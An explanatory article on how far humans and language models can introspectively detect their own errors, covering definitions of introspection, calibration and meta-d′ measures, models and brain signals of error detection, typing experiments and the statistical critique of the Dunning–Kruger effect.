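# Limits of introspective access to one's own errors in humans and AI systems

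## What does it mean to know one's own errors by introspection?

Introspection is a way of learning about one's own mind from the inside. People use it when they ask themselves whether they are sure of something or why they got something wrong, but it is not always reliable. They make mistakes they do not notice, and they give confident but false accounts of their own thinking. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do both too. Psychologists have studied introspection in people for more than a century, but most of the work on it in language models dates from 2022 or later.

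Suppose a diner adds up three items on a restaurant bill, 18, 27 and 36, and confidently writes 71 instead of 81. When a friend finds the mistake, she says at once that she must have read the 27 as a 17, which would indeed give 71. But her jottings show that she copied the 27 correctly and carried a 1 to the tens column instead of a 2. She believes her explanation, and it fits the wrong total as well as the true one does.

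The diner in the restaurant could have known four things about her error: that it had occurred, how likely it was, where it lay, and what caused it. A person can easily know one of these without the others. She can sense that a total is off without knowing which column is wrong. If she knows that she gets one in twenty sums wrong, she knows how likely an error is, but not whether this sum contains one. Redoing the addition shows her which digit is wrong, but not why she wrote it. The diner knew none of the four until her friend told her that the total was wrong, and the cause she then gave was incorrect.

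### Slips, gaps and biased judgments

The wrongly carried digit is a slip of execution, because she knows how to add but did it badly this time. Other errors come from a gap in knowledge. If the restaurant adds a service charge she has never heard of, her total can be wrong even if her arithmetic is perfect. She may also make a biased judgment, and think the bill reasonable because the wine list opened with a bottle at 400 and everything after it looked cheap.

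The evidence on self-knowledge differs between slips and gaps in knowledge. After a slip, the mind already holds what it needs to produce the right answer, so the wrong answer conflicts with what the person knows, and experimenters can look for signs of that conflict. A gap produces no such conflict, and the most a person could notice is that they are guessing. Researchers study gaps by asking people questions, recording how confident they are in their answers, and comparing that confidence with whether the answers were correct.

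Bias is harder to notice in oneself, because a single biased judgment often has no correct answer to check it against. A diner who saw the expensive bottle may call the bill reasonable and be right. The bottle's influence shows up only when diners who saw it give different ratings from diners who did not, and no individual diner has that comparison available. So an experiment showing that people quickly catch their typing mistakes is very weak evidence that they can notice what swayed their judgments.

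### What counts as introspection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives three conditions that few philosophers dispute. Introspection must produce judgments about mental states rather than the outside world, it must concern only one's own mind, and the states must be current or very recent. Many philosophers also require the process to be fairly direct, to detect a state that already existed, or to involve a special act of reflection, but they disagree about these conditions. Introspection can be defined as forming a judgment about one's own current or recent mental or internal states by a method unavailable to anyone else. This definition keeps to the widely accepted conditions and leaves open whether machines have minds.

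On that definition, adding up the bill a second time is not introspection, because the friend can do it just as well. Strictly speaking, nobody introspects an error, since whether 71 is the right total is a fact about arithmetic, not about the diner's mind. She might introspect a state that tends to accompany errors, such as hesitation, a sense of having guessed, or a memory of losing her place in the column. How much this helps depends on how closely such states correlate with actual mistakes. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes an extreme case. A person who vividly hallucinates a target and reports with high confidence that it was there may be describing her own experience accurately, but the experimenter will still score her report as a confident error.

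Self-monitoring is much broader than introspection and covers any process that tracks how well one's own thinking or acting is going, whether or not one can report on it. A walker who stumbles and rights herself before she notices has monitored her balance without introspecting. Psychologists often use the umbrella term metacognition, which *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) defines as a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes and its ability to monitor and control them. The term is used even more loosely for language models. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani et al., 2026) found no agreed definition, and some researchers apply the term to any model that revises its own output.

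Researchers disagree about where self-monitoring ends and introspection begins. The philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish say that a system introspects when it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use that information to control its behavior. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, objects that this definition includes the ordinary self-regulation of many systems that nobody thinks of as introspecting. That seems right, since their definition cannot distinguish the walker's recovered balance from the diner's sense of having guessed. Zakharova also argues that language models cannot introspect, because they contain no lasting subject whose states their reports could be about. This second argument matters less for errors, because a system could reliably flag its own mistakes without being a subject of any kind. Zakharova would call that functional self-monitoring.

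Two more terms concern what comes out of the process. A self-report is whatever a person or model says about its own states, reasons or reliability, whether or not introspection produced it. A confabulation is a sincere but false account of one's own reasons or states, which the speaker produces without any awareness of making it up. The diner's story about the misread 27 is both. Had she invented it to save face, it would be a self-report and a lie. (Whether anything that a language model writes is sincere is an open question, so the word "confabulation" fits models only loosely.)

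### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. It turns each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer recomputes the lists and mixes in information from earlier in the text. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", for example, "Paris" might get 0.95, with the rest spread across thousands of other tokens. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. It nearly always draws the most likely token when a setting called temperature is low, and raising the temperature makes it draw unlikely tokens more often.

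Many models write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text consists of ordinary tokens that the model takes as input when generating what comes next, and it is not a direct record of the model's activations.

A researcher who wants to know how uncertain a model is can look at the probabilities it gives its answer tokens or at its verbal confidence, as when it writes "I am 90% sure". The two can disagree, because the stated confidence is itself just generated text. The researcher can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads one piece of information from the model's activations. For *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) trained probes to classify sentences as positive or negative, morally acceptable or not, and true or false. The probes got 73.1% of test cases right on average. A probe's success shows that the information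 is present in the activations, but not that the model can put it into words.

### Two conditions, and a weaker view

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense: privileged access and second-order computation.

Privileged access means having information about oneself that an observer with the same outside evidence does not have. In an example from Aoki and colleagues, you know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face or from what you tell them. Under their definition for language models, a model has strict privileged access to a quantity if it can reliably recover that quantity from its internal states, but an observer who sees only its input and output texts cannot.

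Second-order computation means that the report comes from a representation about another representation. Singh and colleagues give "My answer was produced by guessing" as one example. They add this condition because privileged access alone is too easy to achieve. A person asked whether she would enjoy a certain dish may picture it, feel her mouth water, and say yes. Her friend cannot do that for her, but she has only run her ordinary reaction to food and read off the result. A language model could likewise predict its own behavior by internally computing the answer it would give, without needing to represent its own states as such.

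They also give a starker example, a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of an activation vector passes some threshold. The rule could be highly accurate and would have a direct causal link to what it reports, but it would involve no more monitoring than a strip of metal does when it bends with the temperature.

Singh and colleagues concede that nobody has a direct test for second-order computation, but they offer signs that would count in its favor. An internal feature that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to different kinds of abnormality, and the system should use it, for instance to hedge an answer. Researchers should also be able to separate the feature from its usual cue by producing the cue and the abnormality each without the other. These tests require examining the system's internals, which is feasible for a language model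 and much harder for a person. For errors, the condition has a fairly definite meaning. Low confidence may simply reflect the weak evidence that produced the answer, or it may come from a partly separate evaluation of the answer, and theories of human error detection disagree about which is correct.

Not everyone accepts the strong definition. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) treats introspection as a model's hidden reasoning about its own policy, meaning its disposition to respond one way or another, and reports that the most advanced models have privileged access to their policies. Singh and colleagues would presumably ask whether that reasoning is more than the model producing its answer internally before giving it.

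An older view holds that even people have less inside knowledge than they suppose. Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, argued that we learn our own attitudes, such as beliefs and intentions, by using the same capacity for "mindreading" that we use on others. Carruthers (2011), in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, calls this the Interpretive Sensory-Access theory, on which a single faculty interprets both one's own thoughts and other people's. He thinks people can introspect experiences such as inner speech and mental images, but can know their beliefs only through interpretation.

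This inferential view fits the diner fairly well. Her friend might also have guessed her explanation, "I must have misread the 27", and she may have reached it the same way, by asking what would make a sensible person write 71. But even if she has no special method for interpreting her data, she has better data than he does. For example, she may remember murmuring "carry the one", which he could not hear.

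Philosophers disagree about how far the parity between self and other goes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the evidence for it contentious and doubts that complete parity is tenable, since even its best-known advocates allow for some first-person awareness that others lack. Inside knowledge looks weakest when it comes to the causes of one's own behavior. Few current philosophical accounts claim special access to these causes, and one response to the psychological evidence is that introspection could never have reached them. If so, the diner should expect to do little better than her friend on the last of the four questions, what caused the error.

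### Scoring a self-report

Researchers can score a self-report by comparing it with ground truth. An answer key is enough to check a report about whether an answer was wrong. To check a report about what caused the error, researchers usually have to introduce the cause themselves, by giving only some subjects a misleading hint or biasing detail, so that they know what made the difference.

An accurate report may not come from introspection, so it also needs to be compared with the guess of an outside observer who has the same outward evidence. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made this comparison famous in 1977 with human subjects. Aoki and colleagues recount an example from language models that involves the temperature setting. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan (2025) reported that a model could write a sentence and then correctly identify the temperature at which it had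 been running. This seems to require introspection, because the text doesn't state the temperature. But when Song and colleagues (2025) asked a model for a "crazy" sentence, it generally reported a high temperature whatever the real one was, and when they asked for a "factual" sentence, it generally reported a low one. The model was judging by the style of its own text, and a different model that read the same prompt and sentence could guess the temperature just as accurately.

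Whether a model outperforms an outside observer in such a comparison depends on how much the observer may see. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose among products according to random preferences and found that the models could later describe those preferences with some accuracy. An observer who sees only the conversation in which the model gives its description cannot do the same, but one who may give the model many choices can work out the preferences. Singh and colleagues point out that the experimenters measured the preferences this way themselves. Song and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring the model's report to be more reliable than any procedure a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less. Outperforming the observer does not refute the inferential view, because a model that inferred its own preferences from better data would also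 outperform the observer.

Assessing confidence requires finer measures, such as calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right, and discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a person or a model answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and states 90% confidence in every answer. This is overconfidence by 10 percentage points. There is also no discrimination, because confidence is the same for the 80 correct answers and the 20 mistakes, so it wouldn't help anyone choose which 20 to recheck.

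Fleming and Lau describe a contrasting case. A woman answers 60% of general-knowledge questions correctly and gives 90% confidence to each right answer and 80% to each wrong one. Her average confidence is 86%, so she is 26 points overconfident. Yet anyone who knew her record could identify every mistake by reading "80%" as "wrong". Relabeling can fix this kind of poor calibration but not a lack of discrimination, because the ratings then contain no information about which answers are wrong.

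A single combined score can hide this. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. It splits into three parts:

Brier score = outcome variance + calibration error − resolution

Resolution is the part of the score that rewards discrimination. The answerer who always states 90% scores 0.16 + 0.01 − 0 = 0.17, and the woman scores 0.24 + 0.262 − 0.24 = 0.262. Lower scores are better, so she does worse by this measure, although only her ratings would help anyone find an error.

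The usual measure of discrimination alone is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, for every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The woman scores 1.0, while the answerer who always states 90% scores 0.5, the same as chance.

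AUROC has a weakness of its own, which is that it moves with the difficulty of the task. Someone who guesses blindly between two options gets half of them right by luck, and no amount of self-knowledge could tell the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. To correct for this, psychologists start from *d*′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well a person tells two states of the world apart, such as a faint tone and silence:

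*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often a listener says "tone" when there is one, and the false-alarm rate is how often she says it when there is not. *d*′ is the *z* of the hit rate minus the *z* of the false-alarm rate, where *z* converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. Hits of 84% and false alarms of 16% give a *d*′ of about 2. A listener who is much readier to say "tone" might have rates of 98% and 50%, which also give about 2, so *d*′ does not measure a listener's general inclination to say yes.

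Meta-*d*′ measures self-knowledge on the same scale as *d*′. It is the *d*′ that a perfect judge of her own answers would need for her confidence ratings to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the actual person's do. The ratio meta-*d*′/*d*′ shows how much of the evidence behind the answers is also available to the confidence judgments. A ratio of 1 means that a person's ratings separate her right and wrong answers as well as her performance allows. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 as meaning that she has lost 30% of the available evidence by the time she judges her own answer.

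The ratio becomes erratic when *d*′ is close to zero, and it does not distinguish noisy evidence from a shifting standard for "confident". Its standard form also assumes questions of roughly constant difficulty. Researchers have applied it to language models, as Liu and colleagues describe, but the usual test there mixes easy and hard questions, which fits this assumption poorly.

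## How can a mind detect a mistake it has just made?

People often realize that they have pressed the wrong key or written the wrong digit before anyone tells them. This is puzzling if they gave the answer that seemed best at the time, because whatever made a total of 71 look right a second ago should still make it look right now. Weak evidence can make a person doubt her answer, but to judge it wrong she needs something that did not go into producing it.

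Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, built a mathematical model of how people might detect their own mistakes. It describes a task with two possible answers, such as whether a stimulus is moving left or right. The correct answer is coded as −1 for left and +1 for right. The stimulus produces an internal signal in the person, X_act, which equals that value plus random noise. She answers "right" if X_act is above zero and "left" if it is below. Her confidence is the probability that her answer is correct, given all the information she has.

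### Why one signal is not enough

In the simplest version of the model, which Fleming and Daw call first-order, X_act also determines her confidence. Suppose the stimulus moves left, but noise pushes X_act up to +0.05. She answers "right", and if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, her confidence is about 0.52. If the noise had pushed X_act up to +2, she would still be wrong, but her confidence would be 0.98. Her confidence can never fall below 0.5, because she would have answered "left" if X_act had made "left" more likely. She can therefore feel that she is guessing but can't conclude that she has made a mistake.

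A first-order system can still appear to detect errors. In many experiments, confidence in right answers rises as the stimulus gets stronger, while confidence in wrong answers falls. Fleming and Daw got the same pattern from the first-order model, so the pattern alone doesn't show that people sense their mistakes. When the stimulus is strong, noise rarely pushes the signal across zero, and when it does, the signal usually ends up close to zero. Errors therefore come with weak signals and low confidence, even though no process checks the answer.

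One way to detect a mistake is to get more evidence after the choice. If X_act was +0.5 and a further sample of −1.5 comes in after the choice, the total is −1, and confidence in "right" drops to 0.12. Fleming and Daw call this the postdecisional model. The extra sample can come without a second look at the stimulus, since the brain may still be processing what it took in before the choice. *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments* supports this with electrical recordings, which show that neural evidence keeps building up after people choose, even when the stimulus has stopped, and that it feeds into their later judgments of whether they were correct.

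### A second signal

Fleming and Daw's own proposal, the second-order model, includes a separate signal, X_conf. It also equals the truth plus noise, but its noise only partly matches the noise in X_act. The person does not have X_act itself when she evaluates her answer. She has X_conf, she knows what she chose, and she has some idea of how reliable her choices are:

confidence = P(choice correct | X_conf, choice)

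If both signals have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 and she has chosen "right", the choice itself is evidence, because she chooses "right" 84.1% of the time when it is correct and 15.9% of the time when it is not. This favors "right" by about 5.3 to 1. X_conf multiplies those odds by *e*^(2 × X_conf). At X_conf = −1, the multiplier is 0.135, which lowers the odds to 0.72 to 1, or a 0.42 probability that "right" is correct.

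| X_conf | Probability of "right" from X_conf alone | Confidence after choosing "right" |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| −2 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

At −1 she thinks she has probably made a mistake, and at −2 she is nearly certain of it. When X_conf is zero, it carries no information about the stimulus, but she is still 84% confident because she usually gets these right.

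With these numbers, she gives a confidence below 0.5 to 57% of her errors and 3% of her right answers. The share of errors she can detect falls as the noise in the two signals becomes more correlated, to 34% at a correlation of 0.5 and 13% at 0.9. At a correlation of 1, X_conf always has the same sign as X_act, so the model reduces to the first-order one and she detects no errors. Fleming and Daw found the same trend in their simulations. For example, if a smudge on the bill makes a 7 look like a 1, rereading the bill will not help the diner, however carefully she does it.

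Fleming and Daw first derive the equation for two people, one who acts and one who rates the actor's chances of being right, and then apply it unchanged to a single person. Judging one's own choice is on this account the same computation as judging someone else's. That is close in spirit to Carruthers's view that people know their own attitudes by interpretation. It also has an awkward consequence. The two signals probably correlate more strongly within one head than between two, so a friend whose view of the stimulus is no better than the person's own could detect more of her errors than she does. (On the figures above, he would detect 57% of them with an independent view, and she would detect 13% at a correlation of 0.9.)

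X_conf is a second reading of the stimulus, not of the person's own mind. In the model, her knowledge about herself consists of what she chose and how far to trust her choices.

### Testing the model

The second-order model makes a prediction that the other two do not. If a person uses her own choice as evidence when she judges her confidence, then making the choice should change that confidence. Ratings given after a choice should separate right answers from wrong ones better than ratings given before it, and they should be lower on average. Fleming and Daw found a published test of this after they had run their simulations. Siedlecka and colleagues showed people a word and asked whether it solved an anagram they had studied. Some people answered and then rated their confidence, while others gave the rating first. Ratings from those who answered first separated right answers from wrong ones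 better, and were also lower, though not significantly.

*Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two more experiments in which confidence ratings became more informative once people had information about their own action. Average confidence fell in only one of them. Fleming and colleagues provided some causal evidence by applying magnetic pulses to the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, while people made difficult visual judgments. Pulses that conflicted with the person's response lowered confidence in correct answers, and pulses that matched it raised confidence, but accuracy stayed the same. So the prediction about discrimination has held up well, but the prediction about average confidence has held up less well.

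The model also accounts for cases where people's self-knowledge is much worse or better than their performance would suggest. People with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but they can guess what is there far better than chance. They have little idea which of their guesses are right, as one would expect if X_act is good and X_conf is poor. In other cases, the meta-*d*′/*d*′ ratio is above 1, which means that people judge their answers better than the evidence behind those answers should allow. Maniscalco and Lau, who devised the measure, suggested that such values might come from estimation errors. Fleming and Daw say they see them routinely, and their model produces them whenever X_conf is much less noisy than X_act.

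It is still unclear whether people have two signals. Maniscalco and Lau found that a model in which confidence is a noisy copy of the evidence behind the choice fit rating data better than models with two parallel streams. In a rival model of memory, also with two samples of evidence, a higher correlation between the samples makes confidence more informative, the reverse of what Fleming and Daw predict. Fleming and Daw don't claim that all confidence is second-order. Their strongest argument against a purely postdecisional account is that people seem to detect some errors too quickly for much new evidence to have come in.

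### Two brain responses to an error

Much of the evidence on how quickly people detect their own errors comes from slips in fast, easy tasks. *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error-Related Negativity* (Dumsky, Maier and colleagues, 2025) credits Rabbitt (1966) with showing that people can signal such slips very reliably within a fraction of a second. Electrodes on the scalp pick up two responses to these slips. The error-related negativity, or ERN, is a dip in voltage over the front and middle of the head that peaks about 50 milliseconds after the wrong key press. The error positivity, or Pe, is a rise in voltage further back, between 200 and 500 milliseconds after the key press.

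Researchers disagree about whether the error-related negativity (ERN) signals a mismatch between the actual and correct responses, a conflict between two active responses, or an outcome worse than expected. Dumsky and colleagues point out that all three accounts require the brain to have some representation of the correct response, as it does after a slip.

The evidence is mixed on whether the ERN marks the moment a person notices an error. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues (2001) used a task in which people had to look away from a target as soon as it appeared. People's eyes often jumped to the target anyway and then quickly corrected course, often without the person noticing. *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* (Kirschner, Humann and colleagues, 2020) lists this experiment among many that found no relation between the size of the ERN and whether people noticed the error, though other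 experiments did find one. The results for the Pe are much more consistent. In several studies, including the one on eye movements, it appeared only when people were aware of their error.

The timing of the Pe also fits awareness of an error better than it fits the error itself. Murphy and colleagues (2012) asked people to press a button as fast as they could whenever they noticed a mistake, and measured the Pe on each trial. According to Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier's *Assessing error awareness without relying on introspective judgment?* (2013), the size and timing of the Pe were more closely related to the button press than to the mistake, and the Pe predicted the press well before it came. Boldt and Yeung found that the brain activity that marks detected errors also predicts how confident people are in their correct answers. This supports Fleming and Daw's idea of a single scale from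 certainty of being wrong to certainty of being right.

Dumsky and colleagues tried to produce errors that people could notice but that would cause no ERN. Their 33 participants saw a row of seven letters and had to press one of three keys according to the middle letter. The letters on either side always belonged to a different key, and participants knew that pressing the key for those letters was always a mistake. On a third of the trials, a meaningless mask replaced the middle letter. Participants who responded to the side letters on these trials could know that they were wrong, but not which response would have been right. After each response, they pressed another key to report that it was correct, that it was an error, or that they were unsure.

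Twenty-one of the participants reported 81.6% of these errors, about as many as when the middle letter was visible. When they pressed one of the other two keys, they said "unsure" 93% of the time and "error" only 2.9% of the time, so they were not just calling everything an error. With a visible letter, the same kind of error produced an ERN of −1.25 microvolts and a Pe of 2.75 microvolts, both relative to correct responses. Without a letter, the ERN was −0.08 microvolts, which is indistinguishable from zero, but the Pe was still 2.43 microvolts.

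The Pe result is solid, but the missing ERN is a little less secure. Nobody can be correct on a trial without a middle letter, so responses on those trials had to be compared with correct responses from trials that showed the letter for 133 milliseconds. Using correct responses from the 250-millisecond trials instead gave a significant negative difference of about half a microvolt. Dumsky and colleagues attribute this to differences between the two sets of correct trials, which is plausible. But the ERN without a letter was also not significantly smaller than the ERN after 133 milliseconds, and the test for whether the ERN and the Pe behaved differently across conditions just missed significance (*p* = .054). The study makes it likely that people can notice an error without an ERN, but a replication with more people would be useful.

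If the finding holds, some people can notice an error without having a correct answer to compare their response with. The participants who caught these mistakes knew which key they had pressed, had seen the side letters, and remembered the rule. An onlooker with the same information could have drawn the same conclusion, so by the definition in the previous section this was self-monitoring but not necessarily introspection. The other 12 participants reported few or none of these errors, although they did as well as everyone else when the letter was visible. They may have relied on the early signal and ignored the rule.

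### Errors that go unnoticed

People notice most of their slips in tasks like this, so the unnoticed ones are hard to study. Niessen, Wickert and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the behavioural correlates of error awareness*, designed a task to produce more unnoticed errors. The screen always shows four targets, for example a blue ball, a green ice cream, a red chair and a yellow bird. Two more pictures then appear above them. If one of these matches a target in both color and category, such as another green ice cream, the participant should choose that target (rule 1). If neither does, she should choose the target whose color and category are both missing from the two pictures (rule 2). The time limit for answering tightens when she does well. After each answer, she says whether it was correct by choosing "yes", "maybe yes", "maybe not" or "no".

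In the first study, 21 people made errors on 18.3% of trials and detected 69.1% of them. They made about as many errors under rule 1 as under rule 2, but they detected only 48.7% of their errors on rule 1 trials, compared with 87.1% on rule 2 trials. A second study with 20 new people gave almost the same rates and showed where the difference came from. Every rule 1 trial includes one target that would be correct under rule 2, and people chose that target in 76% of their errors on these trials. In those cases they missed the match and applied rule 2 correctly, and they detected only 36.1% of these errors.

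This looks like what happens in the model when both signals share their noise. Someone who overlooks the matching picture and then checks her answer against rule 2 will find that it passes. She also couldn't look again, because the pictures disappeared once she answered. This is only an interpretation, since Niessen and colleagues didn't measure any correlation between the signals' noise. But it fits better than the idea that people were careless about checking, because they were good at catching errors on rule 2 trials under the same conditions.

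Niessen and colleagues describe the 48.7% as chance level, which seems too pessimistic. The same participants wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of their correct answers on rule 1 trials. They were nearly always right when they said an answer was wrong, but they said so too rarely.

### Unaware, or just unwilling to say so?

People who report an error only when they are very sure of it would also produce that combination of few false alarms and many misses. This is the main objection to research on unnoticed errors. In the worked example with independent signals, a person who reports an error whenever her confidence is below 0.5 will report 57% of her errors. If she reports one only when her confidence is below 0.2, she will report only 30%, although she has the same information. An experimenter would count the rest as unaware errors, even though she strongly suspected some of them.

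The way experimenters ask can make this worse. Many studies give people a button to press only when they notice a mistake, and Kirschner and colleagues warn that this may bias them toward not reporting, especially when the next trial follows quickly. In their own experiment, participants had to judge their response after every trial. This bias may also explain some of the disagreement about the ERN. Klein, Danielmeier and Ullsperger (2013), in *Editorial for E-Book*, recount that Shalgi and Deouell took people's confidence in their reports into account and found that the ERN was related to awareness after all.

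A strict criterion probably cannot explain the results of Niessen and colleagues, though. Their participants could say "maybe not", and they earned three points for every correct verdict, hedged or not. Anyone who thought an answer was more likely wrong than right therefore stood to gain points by saying so. But participants used the two "maybe" options in only 4% of their ratings, so they probably had few suspicions that they didn't report.

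Dumsky and colleagues used a more direct test. A strict criterion changes which errors a person reports, but not how much evidence of error she has. If the Pe reflects that evidence, its average size over all errors, reported or not, should be the same in people with strict and lenient criteria. The Pe was smaller in the 12 participants who rarely reported errors on trials without a middle letter, so they seem to have had less evidence rather than a stricter criterion. The argument is good, but it relies on a small group and on the assumption that the Pe measures accumulated evidence, which not everyone accepts.

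Typing offers another way around the objection, because the experimenter can change what people see. Logan and Crump (2010) showed skilled typists 600 five-letter words one at a time, as described in Scientific American's *Fingers Know When You Type Wrong*. On the screen, the computer sometimes inserted an error into a correctly typed word and sometimes silently corrected a typist's error. According to *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing*, the typists took the blame for inserted errors and did not report real ones that the computer had corrected. But their typing slowed down only after real errors.

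A strict criterion could explain why the typists failed to report the corrected errors, but not why they reported errors they had not made. It was reasonable for them to trust the screen, which normally shows what one has typed. But some part of the process that controlled their fingers distinguished real errors from false ones, and their reports were based on different evidence. According to Science News' *The fingers don't lie*, Logan takes this as a sign of two systems, a lower one that types and a higher one that assigns credit and blame.

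Slowing down is not always such a clear sign. In Niessen and colleagues' task, people took an average of 1,476 milliseconds to respond after an error and 1,446 after a correct answer. Response times after detected errors (1,465 milliseconds) and undetected errors (1,485) did not differ significantly. That would fit the typing result, but a study of 21 people could easily have missed a modest difference. Several earlier experiments, including Nieuwenhuis and colleagues' eye-movement experiment, found more slowing after errors that people had noticed.

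Typists also repair errors that they later say they did not make. Pinet and Nozari (2022), in *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, collected 14,841 typing errors from people who heard a word and had 1.8 seconds to type it. They then had to say whether they had made an error, and the instructions stressed that a corrected error still counted. In the first of two studies, people reported no error on 19.2% of the trials on which they had used the backspace key. In the second, people had to type out "yes" or "no", which made it harder to give a wrong answer by accident, and the figure fell to 10.3%. In those cases the experimenters then asked directly whether the person had tried to correct anything, which was a strong hint that they had, but people still said no 61% of the time.

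One explanation for the unreported corrections is that people notice the error, fix it, and forget it a second later. Pinet and Nozari argue against this from where in the word the corrections came. People remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, so forgotten corrections should cluster in the middle of words, and they did not. This argument is weaker than Pinet and Nozari suggest, because it isn't obvious that memory for one's own keystrokes works like memory for a list. People also answered carelessly at times, reporting corrections on 825 trials in which they had not pressed the backspace key. The true share of unnoticed repairs may therefore be lower than the raw figure. But even some unnoticed repairs would count against the theory Pinet and Nozari dispute, which holds that a typist has to restart the word deliberately to repair it.

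## Do people know when they do not know enough?

When a mistake comes from missing knowledge, a person needs that same knowledge to catch it. A typist who types "teh" can correct it because she knows how to spell "the", but someone who thinks "separate" is spelled "seperate" will find nothing wrong however often she rereads it. The best-known claim about such errors, the Dunning–Kruger effect, is that the people who know least overrate themselves most because they know too little to notice how badly they are doing. The overrating is easy to reproduce, but this explanation for it is in serious doubt.

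### The original experiments

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, tested Cornell undergraduates on four tasks. In the first, students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and did well if their ratings agreed with those of professional comedians. The second task used logic questions from a guide to the law school admission test, and the third used English grammar. The fourth was the Wason selection task, in which people see four cards and a rule, such as "if the card has a vowel on one side, it must have an odd number on the other", and say which cards they must turn over to test it. Students then estimated their percentile, meaning the percentage of their fellow students they had outdone. These are the results for the lowest-scoring quarter:

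| Task | All students | Lowest quarter | Actual percentile | Estimated percentile (ability) | Estimated and actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humor | 65 | 16 | 12 | 58 | not asked |
| Logic | 45 | 11 | 12 | 68 | 14.2 and 9.6 of 20 |
| Grammar | 84 | 17 | 10 | 67 | 12.9 and 9.2 of 20 |
| Card task | 140 | 37 | 13 | 55 | 5.5 and 0.3 of 10 |

The best students underestimated their scores. On the logic test, the top quarter scored at the 86th percentile but put their score at the 68th.

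Kruger and Dunning explain the overrating by a "dual burden". Their argument has four steps:

1. In some domains, producing a right answer and recognizing one take the same knowledge. Grammar is their main example.
2. People who lack that knowledge therefore answer badly and also struggle to tell good answers from bad ones, whether the answers are their own or someone else's.
3. People usually give the answer that seems best to them. If they cannot see that it failed, they assume that it succeeded.
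4. So the least skilled will overrate themselves most, and teaching them the skill should make their self-ratings more accurate.

They tested the second step by inviting the best and worst grammar students back to grade five classmates' tests. The grades the top students gave had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom students. The bottom students also did not lower their opinion of themselves after seeing the better work.

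Half of the students in the card experiment received ten minutes of training in logic before reviewing their own answers. Among students in the bottom quarter, those with training correctly judged an average of 9.3 of their 10 answers as right or wrong, compared with 3.5 for those without it. The trained students also lowered their estimate of how many problems they had solved from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

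The theory has limits that its popular versions leave out. Kruger and Dunning don't expect the effect where skill depends on more than knowledge, since a golfer who understands the game perfectly can still hit a bad shot and know that it was bad. They also think the effect occurs only when people know enough to come up with an answer. People who know no Slovenian, for example, rarely believe they can translate its proverbs.

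### The statistical objection

Critics point out that much of this pattern would appear even if the worst and best students understood themselves equally well. As Fortune (2023) explains, people in the bottom quarter score on average at the 12.5th percentile by definition, so any guess near the middle will be far too high.

Suppose everyone has the same weak sense of how they did. They start from the belief that they are somewhat above average, at the 65th percentile, and adjust only slightly for their actual performance:

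estimate = 65 + 0.2 × (actual percentile − 50)

Individual guesses scatter around this line by the same amount at every level. The averages then come out as follows:

| Quarter | Actual percentile | Estimated percentile | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 12.5 | 57.5 | +45 |
| Second | 37.5 | 62.5 | +25 |
| Third | 62.5 | 67.5 | +5 |
| Highest | 87.5 | 72.5 | −15 |

In the example, people in the lowest quarter overrate themselves by 45 points, almost the same as in the humor experiment, and those in the highest quarter underrate themselves, even though everyone has the same level of self-knowledge.

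Kruger and Dunning had anticipated part of this. An extreme value on one measure tends to go with a less extreme value on another. This tendency, called regression to the mean, guarantees that low scorers will overestimate and high scorers will underestimate. But they argued that regression alone should produce errors of equal size at both ends, and their bottom students were nearly four times as far off as their top ones. Regression does produce equal errors if people's guesses center on 50. With 50 in place of 65 in the formula, the errors run from +30 to −30. Starting from 65 makes the errors lopsided, and plenty of independent evidence shows that people on average rate themselves above average.

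Two further effects exaggerate the pattern in the graph. Test scores depend partly on luck, so sorting people by score puts many of the unlucky ones in the bottom quarter, where even a sensible self-rating will look too high. Also, people at the very bottom of a scale can misjudge their score only by overestimating it. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) bases its explanation on this limit.

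Part of the overrating in the lowest row of the example is due to luck, but the rest is real. However, the graph can't establish that the people in that row have less insight than everyone else, or that a lack of insight causes them to overrate themselves.

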